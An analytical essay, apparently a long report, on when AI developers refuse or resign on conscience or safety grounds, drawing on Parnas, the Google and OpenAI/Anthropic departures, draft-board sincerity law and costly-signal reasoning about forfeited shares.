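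Missile defence software would be especially hard to make reliable. Programmers would have to write it without knowing how the enemy's missiles and decoys would behave, or which of their own sensors and computers would survive an attack, and they could never test it under realistic conditions. Military software usually becomes reliable because programmers correct it in the field, and Parnas recalled debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. A nuclear war would be over before programmers could make such corrections. He concluded that the system might be built but that nobody could ever be confident it would work.

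Parnas insisted that his conclusions were not political and that he had never objected to defence work in general, which makes him sound like the valve engineer. But a panel member with technical doubts could have stayed and written them into its report. *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that some people made this criticism at the time, because the panel existed to explore such problems. His answer seems to have been a moral one. According to the introduction to a 1987 interview with him, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, he felt that the public was being misled and did not want to take part in a fraud. He subtitled a later chapter on the episode, *SDI* (1988), "A Violation of Professional Responsibility". His refusal therefore combined all three grounds, but the other two depended on his technical judgement, because there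 would have been no fraud if the software could have been made trustworthy.

Other experts disagreed with him. The panel he had left, the Eastport Study Group, reached a favourable conclusion about the software in *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986). In a letter written a month after the resignation, John McCarthy (1985), one of the founders of AI research, accused scientists who made such arguments of "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against missile defence.

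AI developers who call a system unsafe can expect to be accused of political motives, as Parnas was, particularly if they also favour slowing AI development. Parnas did have strong moral views, at least by 1987, when he told an interviewer that he would not work on nuclear weapons for any country. But he had published his technical reasons, including the difficulty of testing the software, and other people could check them whatever they thought of his politics.

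### Is a safety refusal just part of the job?

One could argue that an engineer who refuses on safety grounds has no need to mention conscience, because refusing to approve a dangerous system is part of an engineer's job, just as refusing to sign false accounts is part of an accountant's. If engineers call their objection a matter of conscience too early, a well-meaning manager may also treat it as a private scruple and reassign them without ever looking at the test results.

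Appealing to a professional rule works less well when the rule is unclear. Structural engineers can check a design against detailed building standards, but AI developers have few agreed standards for how much risk is acceptable in a release. Ana and Ben could both follow the ACM code carefully and reach opposite decisions. The codes also give more guidance on reporting a danger than on what to do if the employer hears the report and goes ahead anyway. An engineer who still refuses then, and may lose the job for it, is usually acting on conscience. That conviction may well come from the profession, which is why NSPE's board could describe a conscience informed by its code. So it makes sense to argue from the evidence first, and to appeal to conscience once the company has considered the evidence and decided to proceed.

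Another reason for AI developers not to rely on professional duty alone is that no profession can enforce it. A civil engineer who refuses to approve unsafe plans can tell the client that engineers can lose their licence for doing so. AI developers have no licence to lose and no binding code. The ACM and the IEEE can discipline only their own members, and anyone they expel can keep building AI systems. An AI developer who refuses to sign off on a system therefore can't claim that the profession leaves them no choice, and a colleague who signs off instead has no licensing board to fear.

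## Who has refused or resigned at AI companies, and over what?

Most AI developers who have publicly objected to their company's work resigned, and very few have publicly declined a task and stayed. The clearest early example comes from Google in 2018, where the engineers were worried about war rather than an unsafe AI system.

### Nine engineers at Google

In early 2018, Google's cloud division wanted to sell more computing services to the US government. To compete for the most sensitive work, it needed an "air gap", which physically separates one customer's computers from the rest of a network. Security agencies like to know which machine holds their data so they can wipe it if necessary. Amazon and Microsoft already had certificates to handle sensitive or classified data, but Google didn't. Without the air gap, it might struggle to win parts of a Pentagon contract worth $10 billion or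 more.

A group of influential Google engineers refused to build a security tool that would help the company win military contracts. They weren't persuaded that Google should use its technology to help the government wage war, according to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), which relied on four current and former employees. One person told Bloomberg that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, listened to the objections and said the company would postpone the feature. Another said the group had succeeded in reducing the feature's scope. Google declined to comment, and the sources would not name the engineers, whom admiring colleagues called the "Group of Nine".

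This case fits the working definition well, though the engineers were more like the pacifist who won't design a missile than the engineer with the faulty valve. Nobody claimed that the air gap itself was dangerous, and no test result would have resolved their objection.

Bloomberg noted that the feature was not technically very difficult, so Google could easily have found other people to build it. The nine may have won their concession partly because managers feared wider unrest. Staff were already angry about Project Maven, a contract under which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. More than 4,000, roughly 5% of full-time staff, signed a petition against it, and a dozen resigned in May, as iTWire reported. Not everyone who resigned objected to military work itself. Tyler Breisacher, a software developer who left in April, complained that managers had not been clear about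 the contract or about how the Pentagon was using Google's software.

Google promised not to renew its Maven contract and published principles that ruled out weapons work but not other sales to the military. By November 2021 it was pursuing another large Pentagon cloud contract, according to Fortune (2021). A Defense Department official said Google's managers had been "caught flat-footed" in 2018 and suggested they were now better prepared for a fight with their workers.

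OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less accommodating than Hölzle when his staff raised concerns about Pentagon contracts. The Decoder reported that he told them they might think one military operation good and another bad, but "You don't get to weigh in on that". Altman was talking about who decides how the military uses the technology, so an engineer could accept his answer and still refuse to do the work.

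### What researchers said they would do

The protests at Google raised the question of how many other researchers would do the same. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) asked people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They emailed 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 answered at least part of the survey.

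Each respondent considered two military uses of AI, picked at random from three: lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and logistics software. They said how strongly they supported or opposed other researchers working on each one. Zhang and colleagues then asked those who were opposed what they would do if their own organisation took on the work.

Autonomous weapons drew the most opposition, with 58% of respondents strongly against working on them, compared with 20% for surveillance and 6% for logistics. Of those who strongly or somewhat opposed work on autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid working on the project themselves, 42% said they would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1% said they would do nothing. Of everyone surveyed, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly.

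Google's employees behaved very differently. If 4,000 signatures represented about 5% of the full-time staff, the company had around 80,000 employees, and a dozen resignations come to about one in 6,700. This comparison is rough and probably exaggerates the gap. Most people at Google were not machine-learning researchers, and analysing drone footage is quite different from building a weapon that fires by itself. The survey also counted threats to resign as well as actual resignations, and respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities. Still, people risk nothing by telling a researcher that they would quit, and it would be unwise to expect a third of a company's staff to do it.

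Counting resignations also misses people who take the survey's less drastic option and avoid the project. An employee can do this by quietly moving to another team, which journalists are unlikely to hear about. The survey is now seven years old and asked only about military work, so it doesn't measure how many researchers would refuse to release a model they thought unsafe.

### OpenAI in 2024

The best-known departures over safety began at OpenAI. Jan Leike, who resigned in May 2024, had co-led its Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a line that Fortune (2026) recalled when others who resigned later made the same complaint. Altman replied publicly that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

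Leike complained that OpenAI gave too little priority to the work it had hired him to do. The company had not ordered him to do something he thought wrong. He joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning, so he evidently did not object to building advanced AI at a company whose priorities he trusted more.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who did governance research at OpenAI from 2022, left the same spring. Rothman writes in the New Yorker that Kokotajlo quit in protest because he believed the company was not prepared for the future of its own technology. Kokotajlo thought that alignment, the techniques for making AI follow human commands and values, was falling behind as the systems grew more intelligent.

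He had first tried to change the company from inside, using voice before exit, in Hirschman's terms. In October 2026, New York Magazine published interviews with him and seven other former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, reports his complaint that OpenAI's leaders were good at listening to everyone, saying they agreed, and then doing nothing. He also refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although the company had made signing a condition of keeping his vested shares. He kept the shares in the end.

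Roughly 30 OpenAI staff had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks), and about 14 of them had left by August 2024. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "individually giving up". Hirschman's theory predicts roughly this pattern.

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter demanding "a right to warn" the public. *DOOMSD(A.I.) ALERT* (Barrabi, 2024) reports that they argued AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and listed risks ranging from misinformation to worsening inequality. The letter is closer to whistleblowing than to conscientious objection, because its signatories wanted companies to stop punishing people for speaking about risks and did not ask for a right to decline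 work.

### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February 2026 and posted a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". He mentioned bioterrorism among other dangers and wrote of constant pressure to set aside what matters most, according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). He gave no specific reason for leaving, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* noted. He wrote only that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions".

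Sharma's letter shows a troubled conscience, but it is hard to say what he refused to do. Colleagues who wanted to respond would not have known which decision to change.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned two days later over a much more specific issue, the company's decision to start testing advertisements in ChatGPT. People tell chatbots about their medical fears, their relationships and their beliefs about God, she wrote, and advertising built on that archive could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to understand or prevent. Low (2026) reposted a press report quoting her, and ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* gives the title of her New York Times essay, which compared OpenAI's mistakes with Facebook's.

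OpenAI had said advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers when it announced the tests. Keeping that promise would meet part of Hitzig's objection. The harm she feared falls well below the thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework, so the Safety Advisory Group would have had no reason to stop the tests.

Other senior people left at the same time. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four public departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week, and CNN (2026) called it a wave. They left for varied reasons rather than in a joint protest. Sharma and Hitzig, for example, objected to different things at different companies.

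### Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon worked on making models more capable, whereas Leike and Sharma had worked on making them safe. For three years, first at OpenAI and from May 2026 at Anthropic, he researched pretraining, the early and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. By leaving, he therefore withdrew his labour from the work he objected to.

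Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, before any of his shares had vested. He wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that he thought OpenAI staff had not taken in what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as careful. The blogger Antonin (2026), in *Good people refuse to do bad things*, notes that Coxon called Anthropic's safety work sincere but argued that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners.

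Coxon told New York Magazine that he had been frightened of the next model Anthropic was going to train, or the one after it. He thought the models might soon come up with research ideas as good as a human's and carry them out with little supervision. He made up his mind after talking with the company's head of research about its plans for the coming year, because some of the people involved no longer expected governments to regulate AI in time. According to 不懂经, he first thought that he did not want to take part, then thought of quitting, and only then of telling people.

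The order of those thoughts makes his case look more like conscientious objection than the other resignations do. He had in mind particular future work that he would have been expected to help with, and he wanted no part in it whether or not anyone listened. His post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's, and Fortune attributed the difference more to the political climate than to any new argument.

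Some of Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He said the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team and said he was speaking only for himself, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors will get ahead.

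Their estimates of the danger may differ from Coxon's. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that he told a New York City Council hearing in October that he thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. But a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying is still an enormous risk, and Hubinger evidently did not see it as a reason to leave. People who agree that a technology could be catastrophic may still disagree about whether a careful person should help build it.

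Two other former employees criticised the reasoning that keeps people in these jobs. Jeff Wu, who spent six years at OpenAI before joining and later leaving Anthropic, told New York Magazine that OpenAI justified itself by stressing the benefits of AI and playing down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic stressed the risks and needed its competitors to be the villains. Both concluded that they should build more powerful AI. Kokotajlo called this a moral debt, in which a company does something dangerous today, promises to do good later with the power it gains, and can keep putting off that good as long as its rivals keep going. This criticism is strong against a company that never says when it would stop, but weaker against someone like Hubinger, who does safety research and publicly admits that the problem is unsolved.

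Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, represented the company at the council hearing and said that none of the risks of catastrophe under discussion, whether 1%, 10% or 20%, was remotely acceptable. Coxon and OpenAI agree on this, but they disagree about whether the companies are already running that kind of risk.

### Robinson and the safety reports

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in early October 2026 matters because few people outside the company's leadership can have known more about how it decides that a model is safe enough to release. During his three and a half years there, he oversaw the company's safety reports and led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework.

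In an essay for The Atlantic, Robinson wrote that his former colleagues at OpenAI were smart and hard-working but that the company, rushing from one launch to the next, was "failing to achieve the level of care" he thought necessary. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports his proposal that AI companies should operate like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one human mistake can't cause a disaster. Robinson said that, as far as he knew, he had never met an OpenAI colleague with experience in making aircraft fly safely or preventing reactor meltdowns.

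Robinson's criticism doesn't depend on believing that AI will kill everyone. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi writes that Robinson is not especially worried about human extinction, and faults him for it. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, described him as a sober colleague without an ideological agenda and called the core of his critique correct. That makes Robinson harder to dismiss than Parnas was, because it is hard to claim that he took the job with a political campaign in mind.

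OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. A spokesperson said the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That same week, OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety tests. A defender of the company could fairly say its procedure had worked, but Robinson could reply that a company with enough layers of protection would rely less on catching the problem at the end.

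Robinson led the writing of Astra's report, and OpenAI released the model. About a month later, he left over the company's whole approach. He could have refused to vouch for a model, but he does not appear to have done so.

### Many resignations, few refusals

The public cases differ both in what people did and in why they did it.

| Who | What they did | What they objected to | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
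| Nine Google engineers, 2018 | Declined assigned work | A security feature for military customers | Military use |
| A dozen Google employees, 2018 | Resigned | Project Maven | Military use |
| Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Resigned | The low priority of safety work | Catastrophic risk |
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Resigned | A company unprepared for its own technology | Catastrophic risk |
| "Right to Warn" signatories, 2024 | Published a letter | Weak oversight and limits on speaking out | Several, including misinformation and inequality |
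| Sharma, Anthropic, 2026 | Resigned | Pressure to set values aside | Several, including bioterrorism |
| Hitzig, OpenAI, 2026 | Resigned | Advertisements in ChatGPT | Advertising and harm to users |
| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | Resigned | A race to train ever more capable models | Catastrophic risk |
| Robinson, OpenAI, 2026 | Resigned | Too little care from one launch to the next | Accidents and catastrophic risk |

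Only the nine Google engineers declined a task their employer wanted done, and they did so because they objected to military use. None of these people publicly refused to approve a named model because they judged it unsafe. The closest match is still McDonald, who refused to sign the recommendation to launch Challenger.

A refusal by someone who stays at the company might never become public. Hardly anyone at OpenAI can withhold sign-off. A manager who reassigns a task has no reason to announce it, and the employee has usually promised to keep the company's business confidential. The public knows about the nine engineers only because four people talked to a reporter. A resignation letter is easy to publish and makes a good news story, so the public cases probably understate how often people refuse and stay.

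Employees who stay have mostly used their influence in other ways. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people at the leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes researchers whose skills are so scarce that executives have to listen to them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to work with state lawmakers on regulation, though a spokesperson said that what the company sees in its own technology ultimately drives its positions. This influence has limits. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026) reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers at the start of October. The company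 said they had mishandled sensitive information, which the researchers called a pretext.

These researchers could also refuse work together. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* imagines OpenAI's leaders ordering a switch to a new model design that would make it harder to monitor what the model is doing. An organised group of researchers could decline to build it. If executives answered that Anthropic would build it first, the group could ask its counterparts at Anthropic whether they would refuse too. Like any strike, such a refusal would be partly bargaining, but managers couldn't respond as they usually do, by giving the task to somebody else. Some employees have begun to organise, but joint refusals of this kind are still only a proposal.

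## How can anyone tell whether an objector is sincere?

A manager who hears "I can't in good conscience work on this" has no direct way to check whether the developer means it. American draft boards had the same problem with many thousands of men, and the courts that reviewed their decisions left a record of how they judged sincerity. The boards applied a sincerity test, a procedure or set of signs for judging whether someone holds the belief they profess and is refusing because of it.

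### What the draft boards looked for

Congress exempted men from combat if their "religious training and belief" made them oppose war in any form, and for years it required that the belief concern a Supreme Being. Daniel Seeger would not say whether he believed in God. He told his draft board that he had faith in a purely ethical creed, and a court convicted him for refusing to join the army. In United States v. Seeger (1965), the Supreme Court ruled that the conviction could not stand. The justices asked whether a sincere belief filled the same place in a man's life as belief in God does in an ordinary believer's life, and they decided that Seeger's did.

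Elliott Welsh went further and crossed out the reference to religious training on his form. He won too, in Welsh v. United States (1970). Justice Hugo Black's leading opinion extended the exemption to men whose deeply held moral beliefs would give them no peace if they took part in a war. It excluded men who objected solely for reasons of policy, pragmatism or expediency.

An AI developer's secular conviction that a release would be seriously wrong has the same moral character as Welsh's, although in Gillette v. United States (1971) the Court limited the exemption to men who opposed all war. But Seeger and Welsh don't help much with detecting insincerity, because nobody seriously doubted that either man was sincere. A claim could describe the right kind of belief and still fail. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (1975) heard the case of a serviceman named Lobis, whose superiors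 agreed that his stated belief met the definition but didn't think he had shown that he held it.

In *Witmer v. United States* (1955), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how to judge an objector's sincerity. Philip Witmer was a Jehovah's Witness who worked in a hat factory. In January 1951 he asked his draft board to exempt him as a farmer and promised that his crops would help the war effort, though nobody had worked the land for 23 years apart from a family garden. In the same papers he claimed to be a conscientious objector and said he was not a minister. The board turned him down. Eight days later he asked for an exemption as a minister, and within another week he had left the factory. He later told a hearing that he couldn't accept even noncombatant service, because a boy who makes snowballs is as much to blame as the one who throws them.

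People who knew Witmer told the FBI that he seemed very sincere, and the officer who interviewed him recommended an exemption. The Justice Department disagreed, the appeal board followed its advice, and the Supreme Court upheld Witmer's conviction for refusing to serve. The justices thought his shifting claims justified the board's doubts. They gave some weight, though less, to his lack of evidence that he had expressed his beliefs before.

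The justices could overturn a draft board only if its decision had no basis in fact, so they were not deciding for themselves whether Witmer was sincere. The judges in *United States v. Corliss*, quoting an earlier ruling, called this standard the narrowest known to the law. The evidence against Witmer was also weaker than it first looks. A man can offer to grow food for an army and still be unwilling to shoot, and, as the Court conceded in a footnote, Jehovah's Witnesses teach that all of them are ministers. Someone frightened of the draft may claim every exemption on the form and be sincere about one of them.

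The U.S. Supreme Court case *Ehlert v. United States* (1971) concerned the timing of an objection. Ehlert first claimed to be an objector after his induction notice arrived, explaining that his views had matured once military service became an immediate prospect. His draft board refused to reopen his file, and the Court upheld his conviction six to three. The majority relied on an assurance that the army itself would hear such late claims and would not make the men train for combat while they waited. The majority accepted that a last-minute objection might look suspicious but saw no reason why it couldn't be as genuine as an early one.

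William Douglas, who dissented, wanted civilians to judge these claims. He pointed out that sudden conversions are common in religious history, citing Saul of Tarsus on the road to Damascus. The judges in *United States v. Shomock* made the related point that a man cannot "sincerely" turn his conscience on and off at will. Douglas also quoted Harlan Stone, a future chief justice who had screened objectors during the First World War. Stone had found non-religious objectors, the kind AI companies will mostly meet, the hardest to judge because he had to separate moral scruples from political theories and plain stubbornness.

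### Signs to look for in an AI developer

The most useful evidence is usually what a person said and did before they had anything to gain from objecting. Suppose an engineer wrote to colleagues in March that a model should not have access to the company's code, and in June refused to connect it. Her manager can check the messages. If she first raised the worry the day after a bad performance review, the manager has more reason to doubt her. In *Blalock v. United States*, the judges allowed a draft board to consider that a man had changed his attitude to defence work after learning that his first answer would hurt his claim.

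An objector's statements when refusing are weaker evidence, because anyone can learn the right words. Witmer's statement of belief repeated the legal definition almost word for word. An engineer who recites a company's safety framework may likewise be sincere or just well rehearsed.

The draft law had a safeguard against shirkers. A man whose claim succeeded still had to serve without fighting or, if he objected to that too, do civilian work for the same length of time. A manager can copy this by offering an equally demanding job on another team for the same pay. An engineer who only wants to avoid the objectionable task will probably take it, while one who was hoping for a raise or a long holiday will get neither. But turning the offer down doesn't prove bad faith. If the new job is to make the same model cheaper to run, the engineer may feel that he is still contributing to the system he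 objects to.

Many AI developers would do badly on a simple test of consistency, because they took the job knowing about the dangers they now object to. For example, in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Ben Goertzel traces Coxon's concern about AI to before Coxon joined OpenAI. Goertzel is an AI researcher and a harsh critic of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. He writes that Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation that supports the movement, but admits that the exact sum is "online gossip". He concludes that the public got a misleading story about a programmer who became frightened by his own work.

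Goertzel may be right about the story, but this history makes Coxon look more sincere. Witmer's judges complained that he had no record of his beliefs, and Coxon seems to have had one years before he resigned. But he then spent three years making models more capable, which is harder to explain. A draft board might have treated that work as Witmer's board treated his offer to help the war effort.

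There may be innocent explanations for why an objector took the job. Goertzel notes that 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, had for years encouraged people worried about AI to join the leading companies and change them from within. Kokotajlo has said that he joined OpenAI hoping it would behave more responsibly as its systems improved, and that he lost trust gradually. The work may also have changed since the objector joined, and Ehlert's experience suggests that a distant danger can become a matter of conscience when a person is given the order. These explanations are less convincing if an engineer calls the work seriously wrong, continues it for two more years, and stops the week after a large block of shares vests.

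### What a sacrifice is worth as evidence

A costly signal is an act that is good evidence of a motive because people without that motive would rarely make the sacrifice it requires. The economist Michael Spence made the idea famous in the 1970s with the example of education. Employers can learn something about an applicant's ability from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that able students find the course much easier to finish. Similarly, giving up shares is evidence of conscience if people who act from conscience are much more willing to do it than others are.

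An invented example shows how strongly giving up shares can indicate sincerity. Of 200 people who refuse to work on a release, 100 are sincere and 100 are strategic, meaning that they don't believe the system is unsafe and are refusing for some advantage. Thirty of the sincere objectors would give up their shares, but only three of the strategic ones would. The number of strategic objectors who would do so rises to 15 if fame or a rival's offer would make up for much of the loss.

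| What an observer sees | Sincere objectors | Strategic objectors | Chance that the person is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up the shares | 30 | 3 | 30 in 33, or about 91% |
| Gives up the shares, but fame or a rival repays much of the loss | 30 | 15 | 30 in 45, or about 67% |
| Keeps the shares | 70 | 97 | 70 in 167, or about 42% |

Nobody has measured these percentages, so the results only illustrate the reasoning. The strength of the signal depends on the ratio between the two groups, here ten to one, rather than on the size of the sum. The result also depends on the share of objectors assumed to be sincere at the start. If that share were only one in five, the same sacrifice would raise the chance of sincerity to about 71%.

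Most of the sincere people in the example keep their shares (bottom row), because they have children, debts or plans for the money. Learning that someone kept their shares therefore lowers the chance that they are sincere only from 50% to 42%. A company that treated every objector with shares as a fraud would misjudge 70 of the 100 sincere ones.

### What Kokotajlo and Coxon stood to lose

Kokotajlo risked losing shares he had already earned when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. The agreement imposed a lifelong ban on criticising the company and forbade staff to admit that the ban existed, according to the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

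Kokotajlo wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity he gave up would probably have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) value the equity at nearly $2 million in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. If both figures are about right, the family had roughly $350,000 left.

OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. Getahun reported in Business Insider that Altman said the company had never enforced the clause and that he hadn't known about it. This doesn't much weaken the evidence that Kokotajlo was sincere, because what matters is what he expected when he refused, and he wrote about the money as if it were gone. He may have thought he had some chance of getting it back, since one person in the discussion doubted that the clause would survive in court. But few people would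 risk most of their family's wealth on that chance just to look principled. The risk he took is better evidence that he wanted to speak freely than of why he left, since he could have quit, signed the agreement and kept the money.

The discussion had started when a user called simeon_c suggested that funders of AI safety work should repay some of Kokotajlo's loss, partly to encourage others. That would help people who could not otherwise afford to refuse. It would also make later refusals weaker evidence of sincerity, because a strategic objector who expects repayment gives up much less. Funders would probably still be right to repay objectors, because sincere people should not have to be poorer just so that outsiders can recognise them.

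Coxon's loss is harder to value. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and needed six for his first shares to vest. Everybody who resigns gives up future pay, so his leaving two months before vesting is more telling. If he had wanted only attention, he could have waited until November and had the shares as well. Anthropic went public that month at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Many of the employees who stayed can't sell most of their shares until the spring, as WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* explains, but many of them will be millionaires when they do.

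Employers partly determine how much an employee loses by such a departure. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI dropped its own six-month wait before new employees' shares begin to vest. A new employee who quits OpenAI after four months might therefore keep some shares. Their resignation would be weaker evidence of a troubled conscience than Coxon's, though their conscience could be just as troubled.

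Coxon also still owned shares in OpenAI, which he had accused of gambling with people's lives. He hasn't disclosed how many, but the average equity award at the company is $1.5 million per employee, according to CTech's *OpenAI is paying $1.5 million per employee in equity*. When a Stanford professor asked him in November why he hadn't given the shares up, Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" but said, "I like money, bro," according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He added that he would donate them if he thought it would change anything. A few days later, after people ridiculed him online, he committed to giving their full value to AI safety organisations, which he did not name.

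This pledge is weak evidence, because it costs him nothing until he pays and he made it after keeping the money had become embarrassing. But Coxon is probably sincere. He had been attacking OpenAI while he owned part of it, which a shareholder who cared only about money would avoid. He admitted to a Stanford audience that he liked money, which someone carefully building a reputation for sacrifice would be unlikely to do. He had also volunteered to Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety, which made his own story less dramatic.

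Coxon told the same audience that he was not sure he had been right to leave. He thought he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and he did not rule out going back. His refusal would be consistent with a return to safety research but very hard to reconcile with a return to pretraining.

### Grievances, fame and rival offers

People rarely have only one reason for leaving a job. An engineer might believe that a release would be seriously wrong, resent a manager who passed her over for promotion, and have an offer from another company. It would be unreasonable to call her insincere because of the other two reasons. Welsh had political objections to the military as well as moral ones, and Black's opinion excluded only men whose objections had no moral basis at all. The best test for a mixed case is whether the person would still have refused if they had been promoted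 and had no other offer. Nobody can answer that with certainty, but the order of events often helps.

OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that retaliation in such a case is almost impossible to prove. Her sincerity is easier to assess because she objected before she lost her job. Anger about losing it can't explain the objection, though an earlier quarrel might.

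Complaints that someone first makes after a dismissal deserve more caution. Companies can exploit that caution by firing a critic, whose later complaints then look like resentment. OpenAI's official explanation was that it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, mainly over a document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. Zvi's *OpenAI #8* largely follows Aschenbrenner's account, in which the supposed leak was trivial. An outsider would do better to check what a dismissed employee was saying before the dispute than to guess how bitter they are.

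Coxon plainly wanted publicity. He used his resignation to urge researchers at other companies to "call for different conditions", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. Goertzel thinks that he timed it for maximum effect with help from an organised network. If so, he may have valued the timing more than the shares he lost by not waiting two months, and that loss is weaker evidence of his sincerity than it seems. But someone who believes that everyone is in danger would also want publicity, and even Goertzel thinks Coxon's fears are sincere. Fame counts against sincerity mainly when the objector can make a living from it. Coxon now plans to work for a non-profit organisation, which will probably pay him far less than Anthropic did.

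A job at a rival company is more reliable compensation for resigning than fame is. How much taking one should count against an objector depends on the objection. If an engineer says that nobody should train a certain kind of model and then trains one for a competitor, the new job contradicts the objection. But moving to a more careful company makes sense for someone who thinks their employer is careless. Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety, according to Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Leike made the same move. Because the new job replaced most of what each of them gave up, an ambitious researcher with no moral objection might have done the same. Coxon's second resignation is better evidence of sincerity because he had no offer from a rival.

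### What a sacrifice can't show

Rich objectors have an advantage when sincerity is judged by how much someone gives up. Moneywise reported that some OpenAI employees reached a $30 million limit on how much stock they could sell. One of them could give up another million dollars without changing how they live. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that vested shares he could not yet sell were a huge proportion of his net worth and that he worried about what would happen to them. A new employee with rent to pay and a visa that depends on the job might be unable to go even a month without salary.

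If people judged objectors by the dollars they gave up, a wealthy strategist could seem more sincere than a junior engineer who really was sincere but had less to give up. Comparing the loss with the person's total wealth is fairer, which is why Kokotajlo's 85% is more informative than his $2 million. Even so, a person who loses half of $10 million is still comfortable, unlike one who loses half of $20,000. Managers and courts should therefore let poorer objectors show their sincerity in other ways, such as through old messages, witnesses, or a willingness to take less desirable work.

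A sacrifice also can't show that the objector is right. People have given up their money, and sometimes their lives, for beliefs that were plainly false. When a well-informed researcher gives up shares over a danger, that is some reason to take the danger seriously, but only because of what the researcher knows. An accountant at the company who gave up twice as much over the same model might be just as sincere, but outsiders would learn almost nothing about the model. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger gave up no shares in doing so, but his knowledge of alignment makes his agreement better evidence about the danger than the shares Coxon lost.

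## How serious and how well founded must the safety concern be?

A company may believe an engineer is sincere and still think she is wrong about the danger. Whether this disagreement matters depends partly on what she is asking for. Judges have mostly decided whether to protect objectors from dismissal or excuse them from fighting, and medical ethicists have mostly considered whether to excuse doctors from procedures. An engineer who wants a release stopped is asking for more than these objectors.

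### A belief or an opinion?

British law forbids employers to discriminate against workers because of a religious or philosophical belief. In Grainger v Nicholson, the leading case on what counts as a philosophical belief, Nicholson said that the property company Grainger had dismissed him because he believed that people must urgently cut carbon emissions to avoid a catastrophe. Grainger said it had made him redundant. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *The Grainger case* (2010), he could show that the belief affected his home, travel, food and waste. The Employment Appeal Tribunal ruled in November 2009 that a belief like his could count as a philosophical belief even though it rested on science. He would still have to face cross-examination about whether he really held it, and show that it was the reason he lost his job.

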